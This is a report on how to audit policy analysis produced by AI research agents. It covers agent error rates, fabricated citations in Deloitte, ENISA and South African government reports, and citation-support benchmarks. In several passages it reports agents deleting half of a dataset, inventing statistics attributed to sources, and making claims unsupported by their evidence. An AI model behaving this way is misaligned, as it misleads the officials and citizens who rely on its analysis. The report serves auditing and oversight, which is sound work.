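# Auditing policy analysis produced largely by AI research agents

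## How research agents produce policy analysis, and what an audit must check

Policy analysis means gathering and weighing evidence to help a government or other organisation choose what to do. Its products include reports, evaluations of past policies and composite indices, which combine many indicators into one number, usually to rank countries or companies. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but research agents can now do much of it. Research agents are AI systems that plan and carry out many research steps themselves, such as searching, reading, running code and writing. A deep research agent searches the web and returns a long report with citations. A coding agent writes and runs code on files and data that a user gives it.

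An audit of AI-produced policy analysis traces claims back to their evidence, looks for evidence that is false or given the wrong weight, and establishes who is responsible for mistakes. None of these tasks is new, since human analysts also misquote studies and pick convenient ones. But an agent can produce in an hour a report that a careful reader may need days to check, and the reader does not see most of the steps between the question and the text.

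### Who uses research agents

The most detailed figures on social scientists come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, including 39% of economists, 25% of political scientists and 6% of public health researchers. Anthropic makes one of these agents, Claude Code, and recruited people for a study that offered access to its AI, so the sample probably over-represents researchers interested in AI. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) found that only about 2.1% of scientists whose profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub link to a researcher ID used Claude Code in February 2026. That count covers one product and all the sciences, which explains some of the gap between the two studies.

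Policy researchers routinely use chat assistants but use agents less. The *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM) drew 322 responses in April and May. In the previous year, 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. In a breakdown in PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), 29% used AI coding tools and 19% used specialised research AI. In APPAM's survey, 38% said their institution had no formal rules on AI use, and 91% wanted clearer standards for disclosing it.

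British evidence is mixed. In a survey covered by Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise*, more than half of UK public servants used generative AI, and 41.9% had encountered errors at work caused by such tools. Yet *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* concludes from a survey of think tank analysts and eight interviews that the technology plays "a rather insignificant role" in their analysis and helps mostly with menial tasks. All this evidence dates from spring 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved a good deal since, so current use is probably higher. It also doesn't show how many published policy reports were written largely by agents.

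### One question, from plan to report

Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes a complete run by its two authors, both social scientists. They gave Claude Code a short file of instructions and asked how companies' decisions to leave Russia or stay after the February 2022 invasion differed by country and industry, a question relevant to designing sanctions. In such a run, the agent proposes a plan, which the user can approve or change before the agent starts work. In under an hour, the two had a twenty-page report with charts, statistical analyses and a replication file, which lets someone else rerun the analysis. The errors described below come from tests of other agents, but any of them could occur in a run like this one.

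The agent first plans its work by splitting the question into smaller tasks, and can lose part of the question. If a ministry asked only about companies with factories in Russia, a faulty plan might cover every foreign company that sold goods there. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) broke the visible working of six deep research agents into single actions and claims. The five agents whose planning they could see left between 4% and 28% of the conditions in users' questions unaddressed. The researchers had chosen tasks that tend to provoke errors, so ordinary rates are probably lower.

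The agent searches by sending queries to a search engine, then uses the titles and short excerpts it gets back to choose which pages to open and when to stop. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge (a language model that grades work) label the faults in agents' step-by-step records. An agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped too early on 75 of 100 tasks in one test set. An agent running on another model, MiroThinker, stopped too early on only one task in that set, but wrote poor queries on 47 of 100 tasks in a harder set. Some websites also block automated visitors, and about 8% of MiroThinker's steps on the harder set ended at such a block. If a statistics office or journal blocks agents, its pages will be missing from the evidence, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished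 report.

The agent then selects among the sources it has found. The error to look for is misweighted evidence, meaning real evidence that influences a conclusion more or less than its quality or relevance warrants, including evidence left out. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used much more material from early searches than from later ones, even where the later material was more relevant. The agents were also more likely to use repeated material. Among highly relevant passages, they ignored small clusters of similar text 84% of the time and large clusters 74% of the time. On the Russia question, a press release that forty news sites copied could outweigh the one customs dataset that contradicts it.

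Research agents seem to make more errors when they merge several documents into one summary than when they extract facts from a single page. In a merged summary, "suspended sales" can become "left the country", or one firm's exit can be attributed to a competitor. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks to trace faults in three open-source systems to the step that introduced them. In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 3.8% of extracts from a single document were faulty, compared with 62% of summaries that merged several documents. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second counts missing citations as well as false content. But in another system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of single-document summaries failed the same test, which suggests that merging is the weak spot, though the two systems also run different models.

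Next the agent cleans the data and runs the statistics. Messing, one of the Brookings authors, asked an agent to tidy some code and data files and found that it had deleted half the data. If nobody had noticed, a statistical program would have run on the remaining half and printed a normal-looking table. A fabricated result, meaning a reported number or figure that no data or code produced, is worse. A reviewer can tell it from a real one only with the execution log, the saved record of what the agent did, including searches, commands, code output and discarded runs.

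Drawing a conclusion includes judging whether the evidence settles the question. Zhan and colleagues tested this with 25 questions that they had altered so that no answer existed. Google's agent recognised none of them as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent recognised 20, but got none of the test's 25 answerable questions right. When evidence is missing, some agents make claims that nothing they retrieved supports. Yu and colleagues found such claims in 25 of 100 reports from one deep research system and in 80 of 100 from another.

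The writing stage can introduce faults into material that was sound until then. Hirsch and colleagues traced 85% of the faults in AI-Q's finished reports to the component that assembles the final text. Most were citation faults, in which a claim had lost its source or kept only some of the sources it needed. About three in ten were false content. In a third system, TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, the writing component repeatedly attributed made-up exact statistics to sources that do not contain them. The text can also stray from the assignment, as it did in 51 of 100 reports from one system that Yu and colleagues tested.

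### Five questions for an audit

A reviewer rarely sees all these steps. Five questions cover the errors they can leave behind.

| Question | Error it targets | What the reviewer must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Fabricated reference: a citation to a work that does not exist | Catalogues, publishers' sites, links |
| Does the source support the claim? | Unsupported citation: a citation to a real work that does not say what it is cited for | The relevant passage of the source |
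| Did a computation really produce the number? | Fabricated result | Data, code and the execution log |
| Does the analysis weigh the evidence fairly? | Misweighted evidence | What the agent found and dropped, and what it never found |
| Who answers for the result? | An error that nobody has a duty to correct | Names, contracts and records of review |

Audit checks get much harder as they move from whether a source exists to whether the analysis weighs its evidence fairly. Anyone with a search engine can detect a fabricated reference, which is partly why fabricated references have caused the best-known embarrassments, including Deloitte's report for the Australian government. To judge whether the evidence is weighed fairly, a reviewer has to know the field well enough to notice a missing study.

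Even when a report's links work and lead to relevant pages, those pages often don't support its claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested cited reports from 14 language models of early 2026. For the eleven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages dealt with the right topic, but the pages supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, and 94% of its links led to a relevant page, yet only 48% of its claims were supported. An LLM judge made these calls and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true figures may be somewhat better, but not by enough to close the gap.

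Passing one check is weak evidence that a report would pass the others, because each check examines a different thing. A working link shows that the agent copied the address correctly, not that it understood the page. A page can support a claim word for word while three better studies, which the report omits, contradict it. A program can compute a coefficient correctly from a comparison that makes no sense. Failing one check is also weak evidence that the report would fail the others. A fabricated reference proves that nobody checked the reference list, but the recommendation beside it may still be right.

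### Provenance, reproduction and replication

A reviewer can ask for a claim's provenance, which is the record of its source or data and the steps between that and the text. In *Deep Research on a Loop*, Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026) used agents to update a database of tax expenditures for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. Tax expenditures are the revenue that governments give up through exemptions and reliefs. The run left 129 sources and 136 evidence records, and a reviewer who doubts an entry can start with these.

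Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported result. For the Russia report, a reviewer would run the replication file and compare the new tables with the printed ones. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or a new analysis. Here the reviewer would compile a new list of companies from other records and see whether the same industries left first.

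A finding can be reproduced and still be wrong, though people often treat a successful reproduction as proof. If an agent has deleted half the data and the replication file starts from what remains, every rerun will return the same wrong number. A complete provenance record can likewise trace a claim to a bad source. Replication is a more direct test of whether the claim is true, but a failed replication does not show where the first analysis went wrong, so the reviewer still has to go back to the records.

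### Why good prose no longer counts as evidence

Readers short of time have long judged a report by whether it reads as if its author knew the subject. Economists call such a cue a signal. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, explains that signals are credible to the extent that producing them takes knowledge and effort that not everyone has. A clear, well-organised twenty-page report used to meet that condition, because someone who had not read the studies would have struggled to write it. A language model can now produce such a report even if no person or model has read the studies.

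In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference when a preprint showed no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance when it did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Their method for detecting AI help is imperfect and looks only at abstracts, and the data end in June 2024, before today's kind of agent existed.

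*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzed 69,209 health informatics articles and found that AI-assisted text is not simply a sign of lower quality. Auditors should therefore give style very little weight as evidence of either good or bad research.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

How much an audit must cover depends on how much of the work the AI did. Sometimes a person does the research and an AI system helps with drafting by rewording text, summarising or tidying the references. The analysis is still the person's own, but the AI can introduce a fabricated reference. In other cases, an agent produces the report and a person edits it. The editor may know the subject well but never have opened the sources. In an end-to-end pipeline, agents do everything from the data to the finished paper with little or no human work, as in Project APE, a collection of about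 a thousand policy evaluations.

An auditor has fewer people to ask with each step along this scale. *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research* describes research teams as networks of people and AI systems, and suggests that ties to AI may replace some ties between people. The research assistant who built a table in a traditional team can usually explain it, but an auditor checking a pipeline's table can rely only on the execution log, if anyone kept one.

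In many public failures, outsiders do not know how much of the work AI did. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) discusses three official documents or sets of documents with false or faulty references: threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency; South Africa's draft national AI policy; and the US government's Make Our Children Healthy Again assessment. The signs of AI use that George lists are all in the references. In the American case, the Washington Post found that dozens of footnotes carried a marker typical of citations from OpenAI's tools. The marker is good evidence that someone used one of those tools to find or format sources, but it does not show whether the tool also wrote the argument or a person wrote every sentence and then asked a chatbot for footnotes.

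## Deloitte, ENISA and South Africa: official reports that cited studies that do not exist

Between May 2025 and April 2026, several public bodies released reports without checking that every source existed. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, wrote two of them, one for the Australian government and one for a Canadian province. The others came from ENISA and the South African government. Each time, outsiders found the errors, mostly by looking up a title or clicking a link. The cases differ in how much of the work AI did and in how much of the argument depended on the bad references.

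### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

The Australian case is the best documented, because freedom-of-information requests led to the release of the letters between Deloitte and its client. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automates penalties for jobseekers. The department wanted to know whether the system worked as legislation and policy required. It paid about A$440,000 and received a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a Final Report dated 4 July.

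Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). On 22 August a journalist emailed a list of them to the department, DEWR, which released the email in *Documents released under FOI* (2025). The Final Report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and cited one of them in six footnotes. A law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney.

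Five days later the journalist sent a second list, which appears in another batch of DEWR's papers, *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025). It concerned the Amato case, a Federal Court challenge to "robodebt", an automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and attributed to the judge a quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, but the orders have no such paragraphs and do not contain the quoted words. The case number Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case. The Amato case is real, although some news coverage later called it an invention.

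DEWR's staff had looked at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July they sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including faulty links in eleven footnotes. They had evidently clicked the links, but the citations to invented books and articles didn't include any.

After the story broke, staff checked every entry in both documents and flagged more than forty in the Final Report. Many contained slips, such as a wrong year or a misspelled name, but staff also could not find about ten works that were not on the journalist's list. Deloitte had cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act in a review of whether a system followed the legislation, and staff could not find those sections either.

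### What Deloitte used AI for

Deloitte's first explanation, in a media statement it drafted on 22 August, was that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". It did not mention AI. Deloitte (2025) gave a fuller account in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. DEWR had agreed that the firm could use a ChatGPT-based tool, hosted on DEWR's own systems, to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI system, for what it called publishing tasks: shortening a summary of the Amato case, and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte confirmed that this use had produced the faulty references.

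In the letter, Deloitte also told Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR's deputy secretary replied on 8 September that nobody had told the department that AI had caused them, and asked Deloitte to correct the record. Deloitte wrote in September that staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors, but in an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

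The corrected report, which DEWR published on 3 October, discloses AI use, but apparently not the use that caused the errors. In its list of changes, Deloitte said the new text recorded the use of the agreed tool to support the technical work. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story, quotes the tool's stated purpose as filling "traceability and documentation gaps". The list mentions no disclosure of MyAssist or of ChatGPT's work on the citations. A reader of the corrected report would therefore suspect the code analysis, where the client had approved AI and the released letters mention no mistake. DigiconAsia, however, described the disclosed model as having helped to compile sections of the report.

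According to Deloitte, the team had a list of real sources and an AI tool garbled some of them during formatting. The replacements that Deloitte sent to DEWR partly fit this account. Deloitte replaced the invented Crawford book, cited in six footnotes, with a chapter that Crawford co-wrote, from the same publisher and year. But it cited that chapter in all six footnotes without page numbers, although the original page numbers ran from 45 to 125. It replaced the Adams article on social security with an Adams article about the information commissioner's office, from a different journal and year, and reformatting does not easily explain that difference.

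Two other footnotes contained strings such as "dewr.gov.au+2", which look like the source labels that ChatGPT attaches to answers drawn from the web. AI probably helped find some of the sources as well as format them. The released letters do not show that AI wrote the argument.

### Whether the Australian findings survived

In a note in the corrected version of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte says the updates "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations. But in September, DEWR's deputy secretary wrote that the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis. Rudge also disputes Deloitte's view and, according to DigiconAsia's summary, is concerned that misquoting court cases could undermine a review meant to assess whether a department complies with the law.

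The technical findings probably still hold, since they rest on code analysis, interviews and documents that DEWR supplied, and a nonexistent law article does not affect any of those. Outsiders can't confirm this, however, because Deloitte keeps the interview records and many of the documents on file.

The legal discussion is weakened more, because removing the invented quotation also removed the court's supposed statement on who must prove a debt, and Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of the case. Deloitte also kept a recommendation for a more modular IT system that cited Carney, although the journalist had pointed out that Carney seemed to argue the opposite in the article. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic".

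Only Deloitte has published an assurance that the findings stand, and its own chief risk officer directed the review of the errors. The Department of Finance later asked the firm how independent the investigators were of the project team.

### A health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian business charged almost C$1.6 million for a 526-page healthcare plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, a province short of nurses and doctors. The province published the plan in May 2025. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find. CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use* notes that this was the province's second such case that autumn, after an education report.

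Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, quotes Deloitte Canada as saying that AI did not write the report and that staff "selectively used" it to support a small number of research citations. No outsider has confirmed this. If it is accurate, AI supplied evidence for sentences that people had written, which matters more than using it to format a reference list.

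Deloitte's argument depended more on the bad references here than it did in Australia. Deloitte claimed that payments to recruit and keep staff save money because they cost less than recruiting and training replacements. It cited a cost-effectiveness study of a retention programme for rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, one of the supposed authors, told The Independent that the team never did such an analysis and never had the financial data for one. Deloitte also claimed that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy, citing a paper that one of its named authors said does not exist. Both claims may be true, but without those studies the report gives no reason to believe them. A third claim, that the pandemic increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress, is obvious enough that it depended little on its citation.

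Deloitte and the health department both stood by the recommendations. According to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026), the department said that the plan's long-term value lay in a model for forecasting staffing, and that the false citations did not affect this model. That is plausible, but a forecast of how many nurses the province will need doesn't show whether bonuses or local recruitment is the cheaper way to get them.

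### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA published two reports with faulty sources, in October and November 2025. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* reports that researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious when passages seemed inconclusive and links did not work. According to the magazine Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) in one report were incorrect.

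Some of these addresses had probably never existed, though a dead link alone proves little because websites move their pages. One address, for a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard.

ENISA accepted responsibility, blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make only "minor editorial revisions". Editing sentences would not normally create a new web address, so the tool probably altered the footnotes as well.

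Most of the headline figures do not depend on the footnotes. The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), is based on a dataset of 4,875 incidents that ENISA's analysts had collected. For example, the finding that about 60% of observed intrusions began with phishing was calculated from that dataset, so removing 26 footnotes does not change it.

Other statements do need their sources. Boutemeur and colleagues also write that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide, which a dataset about threats to the EU can't establish. And because the analysts built the dataset mainly from public sources, an outsider would use the footnotes to check what they wrote about a particular attack. George notes that the agency later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links.

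### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. That is about 9%, a higher rate than in the ENISA report. Invented academic papers are typical of language models, but George gives no official account of how the drafters used AI.

The government withdrew the whole policy, so nobody has had to settle whether its proposals are sound without the six citations. The question also differs between a policy and a study, because a proposal such as setting up a regulator can be sensible whatever its footnotes contain, but a claim that a measure reduces harm needs evidence.

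### Refund, correction and withdrawal

DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the total, because the final product fell short of professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. A refund compensates the client but doesn't show readers which sentences to distrust. The amount was based on the payment schedule rather than an estimate of the damage. The Australian Greens objected that the firm kept more than three-quarters of the money (*Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025).

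*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), another Australian Financial Review story, reported that as of December 2025 Australia's Department of Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. A breach could lead to further repayments. The department had also written to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year. The partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte.

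The Canadian province had less leverage. Deloitte Canada said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work" in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. But when a resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, the regulator said it had no jurisdiction, because it oversees only Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, and the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company. Canadian Accountant reports that the province revised its tender forms in January 2026.

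Correcting a report keeps its sound parts in use, but it can make the rest look better supported than it is. Deloitte sent DEWR its first replacement references about seven hours after the department forwarded the journalist's questions. Analysts normally read a source before writing a claim, but these claims were already in print, and at least some of the replacements look like works someone found afterwards to fit them. A more honest correction would mark each sentence that had lost its source, then either delete it or explain what now supports it.

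Readers of the Australian report can't easily see what changed. Deloitte emailed DEWR marked-up copies, but the email was headed "Not for distribution". On its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR said the September version made "a small number of corrections" to references and footnotes. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, with a notice that mentioned only "identified corrections".

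Withdrawing a report is the clearest signal, and it suits a draft that nobody relies on yet. A finished review is harder to withdraw. DEWR had already begun to act on Deloitte's urgent findings about a system that penalises jobseekers, so withdrawing the report would have removed the public explanation for those changes. Courts can also intervene, as in a US case about a health policy that cited non-existent studies.

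### How many references to check

A reviewer with little time might look up a few references at random. The chance that this catches a problem depends on the length of the list, N, the number of bad references in it, K, and the number checked, n. The probability of finding at least one bad reference is

1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good references, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the samples that contain at least one bad one.

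South Africa's list has 67 references (N), of which 6 are fabricated (K). If a reviewer draws ten at random, the first is real with probability 61/67. If it is, the probability for the second is 60/66, and so on down to 52/58 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.36, the probability that the reviewer finds no fabricated references and passes the list as clean. Ten checks therefore find at least one about 64% of the time.

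| References checked | South Africa (6 bad of 67) | ENISA (26 bad of 492) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 64% | 42% |
| 20 | 89% | 67% |
| 30 | 98% | 81% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 94% |

A reviewer would have to check 26 of South Africa's references, or 53 of ENISA's, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad reference. These figures assume that the reviewer picks references at random and recognises every bad one they check. South Africa's list has at least six bad references and may have more, so the chance of catching one there may be higher.

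The same calculation applies to the Australian report, where Deloitte's first list of corrections covered eleven of the 141 footnotes. If DEWR's staff had looked up ten footnotes at random in the week before delivery, they would have had about a 57% chance of finding at least one of the eleven. The check would have taken perhaps an hour and might have prevented the affair.

Checking a sample of references can show that a list is unreliable, but it can't be relied on to find every fabrication. Ten random checks of South Africa's references would have about a two-in-a-million chance of finding all six. If a list of 100 references contained only one fabrication, ten checks would miss it nine times in ten. Even one invented study can matter a great deal if a recommendation depends on it. In Newfoundland, the claim about retention payments depended on such a study.

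### Checking every reference by machine

A program can search publishers' registries, library catalogues and court databases for the author, title and year of every reference, and list those with no close match. Checking 492 references this way takes little more human effort than checking 67, so there's no reason to check only a sample.

A program also checks the last footnote as strictly as the first, which people find difficult. Deloitte's Final Report cited a 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman report under the wrong number in five footnotes. DEWR's staff flagged three of them and marked the other two as accurate. They also accepted citations across the two documents that placed the same Carney article in two different law journals.

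A person still has to check the flagged citations, because policy reports cite factsheets, speeches and unpublished briefs that no registry holds, and a program will flag many of these real works. The citation of Carney's article had the right author, journal, volume and year but the wrong title. A lenient matching rule would pass it, while a rule strict enough to catch it would also flag harmless misspellings.

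Some false references include a working link. Deloitte's Canadian report cited an invented paper on respiratory therapists and linked to a real article on the website of the journal it named. A program that tests only whether links open would pass that entry. To catch the error, the program has to compare the title on the linked page with the title in the footnote.

Looking up references would not have exposed the invented quotation from the Amato case either, because the case exists and the false case number leads to a real judgment. A program might notice that the name and number don't match, but a person or program would have to search the court's orders for the quoted words to learn that the judge never wrote them.

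Checking that cited sources exist will probably catch fewer errors as models improve. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026. When PwC tested early-2026 models, it found few broken links but many cited pages that did not support the claims attached to them. To find those errors, an auditor has to read each source beside the sentence that cites it.

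## Deep research agents: do the cited sources support the claims?

Checking a long report may require comparing hundreds of sentences with the sources they cite. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to make these comparisons in bulk. Their results, like PwC's, suggest that unsupported citations are now much more common than fabricated references.

In 2023, invented references were a bigger problem than real references that didn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Web search has removed most of that error, because an agent can copy a reference from a page it has found. It is less clear that cited sources now support the claims more often. The paper also cites a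 2023 study of search engines that write their own answers, in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. PwC's range for early 2026 was 39% to 77% of claims supported.

### How DeepTRACE turns a report into two matrices

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores a cited answer on eight measures. A script collects the question, the answer, its citations and the source URLs. A language model splits the answer into single statements and separates those that help answer the question from filler. On debate questions, it also labels each statement as for, against or neutral, and rates how confident the whole answer sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. Another program downloads the sources. About 15% fail to load, mostly because of paywalls or missing pages, and are excluded from the calculations that need their text.

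The procedure then fills in two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. A cell in the factual-support matrix is 1 if the source's text supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A program can extract the citations directly, but an LLM judge has to decide whether each source supports each statement, and it made about 80,000 such decisions across the study.

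Suppose someone asks an agent why cities should make buses free. The answer has a filler opening sentence, four statements and four listed sources, A to D. In each cell of the grid below, the number before the slash comes from the citation matrix and the number after it comes from the support matrix.

| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free buses attract more passengers | 0/0 | 1/1 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
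| 2. Most new passengers used to walk or cycle | 1/0 | 0/1 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| 3. Boarding is faster without tickets | 1/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| 4. Cities lose income from fares | 1/0 | 0/0 | 1/1 | 0/1 |

The answer makes five citations, and the support matrix contains four 1s. Only two cells, statement 1 with source B and statement 4 with source C, have a 1 on both sides of the slash. The eight measures are calculated from these counts.

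| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 1 if the answer lacks statements for, or lacks statements against; otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident answer | 1 if the answer is one-sided and has a confidence score of 5; otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Relevant statements | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 4/5 = 80% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites ÷ listed sources | 1/4 = 25% |
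| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/4 = 25% |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that together cover every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 2/4 = 50% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations | 2/5 = 40% |
| Citation thoroughness | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all 1s in the support matrix | 2/4 = 50% |

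Citation accuracy is Σ(C × S) / ΣC and thoroughness is Σ(C × S) / ΣS, where C is the citation matrix, S is the support matrix, × multiplies them cell by cell, and Σ sums all the cells.

Statement 2 shows why the procedure needs both grids. It counts as supported because source B supports it, but the answer cites source A. Listed sources support three of the four statements, but a reader who follows the citations can confirm only two. None of the measures tests the quality of the sources.

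### What DeepTRACE found

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine products, five of which were deep research agents. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and 135 questions from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 2025, so they describe agents more than a year old.

| Measure (%) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
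|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Uncited sources | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
| Source necessity | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
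| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 |

OpenAI's agent gave the best-supported answers by a wide margin. But its average answer contained about 200 citations, and at 79.1% accuracy, about 40 of them pointed to a page that did not support the statement. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer but cited only a third of them, so the length of a source list is a poor measure of how much evidence went into the text.

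Some of the other figures should be treated with caution. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's average answer had about six citations, so its 58% accuracy would mean that three or four of the citations supported their claims, which is hard to reconcile with its unsupported rate of 97.5%. Perhaps many answers had no usable citations and were left out of one average but not the other.

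An answer needs only one statement on each side to pass the one-sidedness test, yet every agent failed on more than half of the debate questions. The questions were slanted, for example asking why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. Officials also ask slanted questions, often without noticing, so the failures matter even if the agents were only answering what they were asked. OpenAI's agent argued for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against a ban when asked why it should not.

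Overconfidence was much rarer than one-sidedness. Copilot's answers were one-sided on 95% of debate questions and overconfident on none, so a careful tone doesn't show that a report has considered the other side. An agent can also draw a slanted conclusion from correct statistics, and these measures would not detect that.

### Real papers, wrong claims

In a separate audit, *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured both whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims, using a single set of citations. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) answered unresolved biomedical research questions. They could search ten biomedical databases for up to ten rounds, and they produced 4,863 citations.

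At the first level, a program looked up the identifier of each cited paper or clinical trial. About 35 identifiers, or 0.7%, matched no record. Jeong's initial count was more than ten times too high because the program had counted records as missing when databases temporarily rejected its requests. Anyone who automates this check could make the same mistake and wrongly accuse an author of inventing papers.

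At the second level, an LLM judge compared the titles and abstracts of 4,649 real works with the claims that cited them and found that 15.9% did not support the claim at all. One model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the text named the right trial. A claim can therefore be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, but the reader can't confirm it from that source.

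Many other citations supported their claims only in part. Their share is 46.7% in Jeong's breakdown by model but 28.1% in the paper's text. The share with no support ranged from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 20.2% for Qwen3.6, except for GLM-5.1, where it was 56.7%, based on only 97 citations.

At these overall rates, a report with 200 citations would contain one or two fabricated references and about 32 real ones that do not support their claims. A random sample of ten citations would have at most a 10% chance of including a fabricated one, but about an 83% chance of including at least one of the 32. A small sample can therefore reveal a support problem even when it misses the fabrications. Each check may take longer in a policy report than in a biomedical one, because many policy sources are long documents without an abstract.

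Jeong also found citation problems in the reference answers that a language model had written to help draft the grading criteria. Nearly all the citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claim. An auditor who judges a report against an AI-written answer could bring similar errors into the audit.

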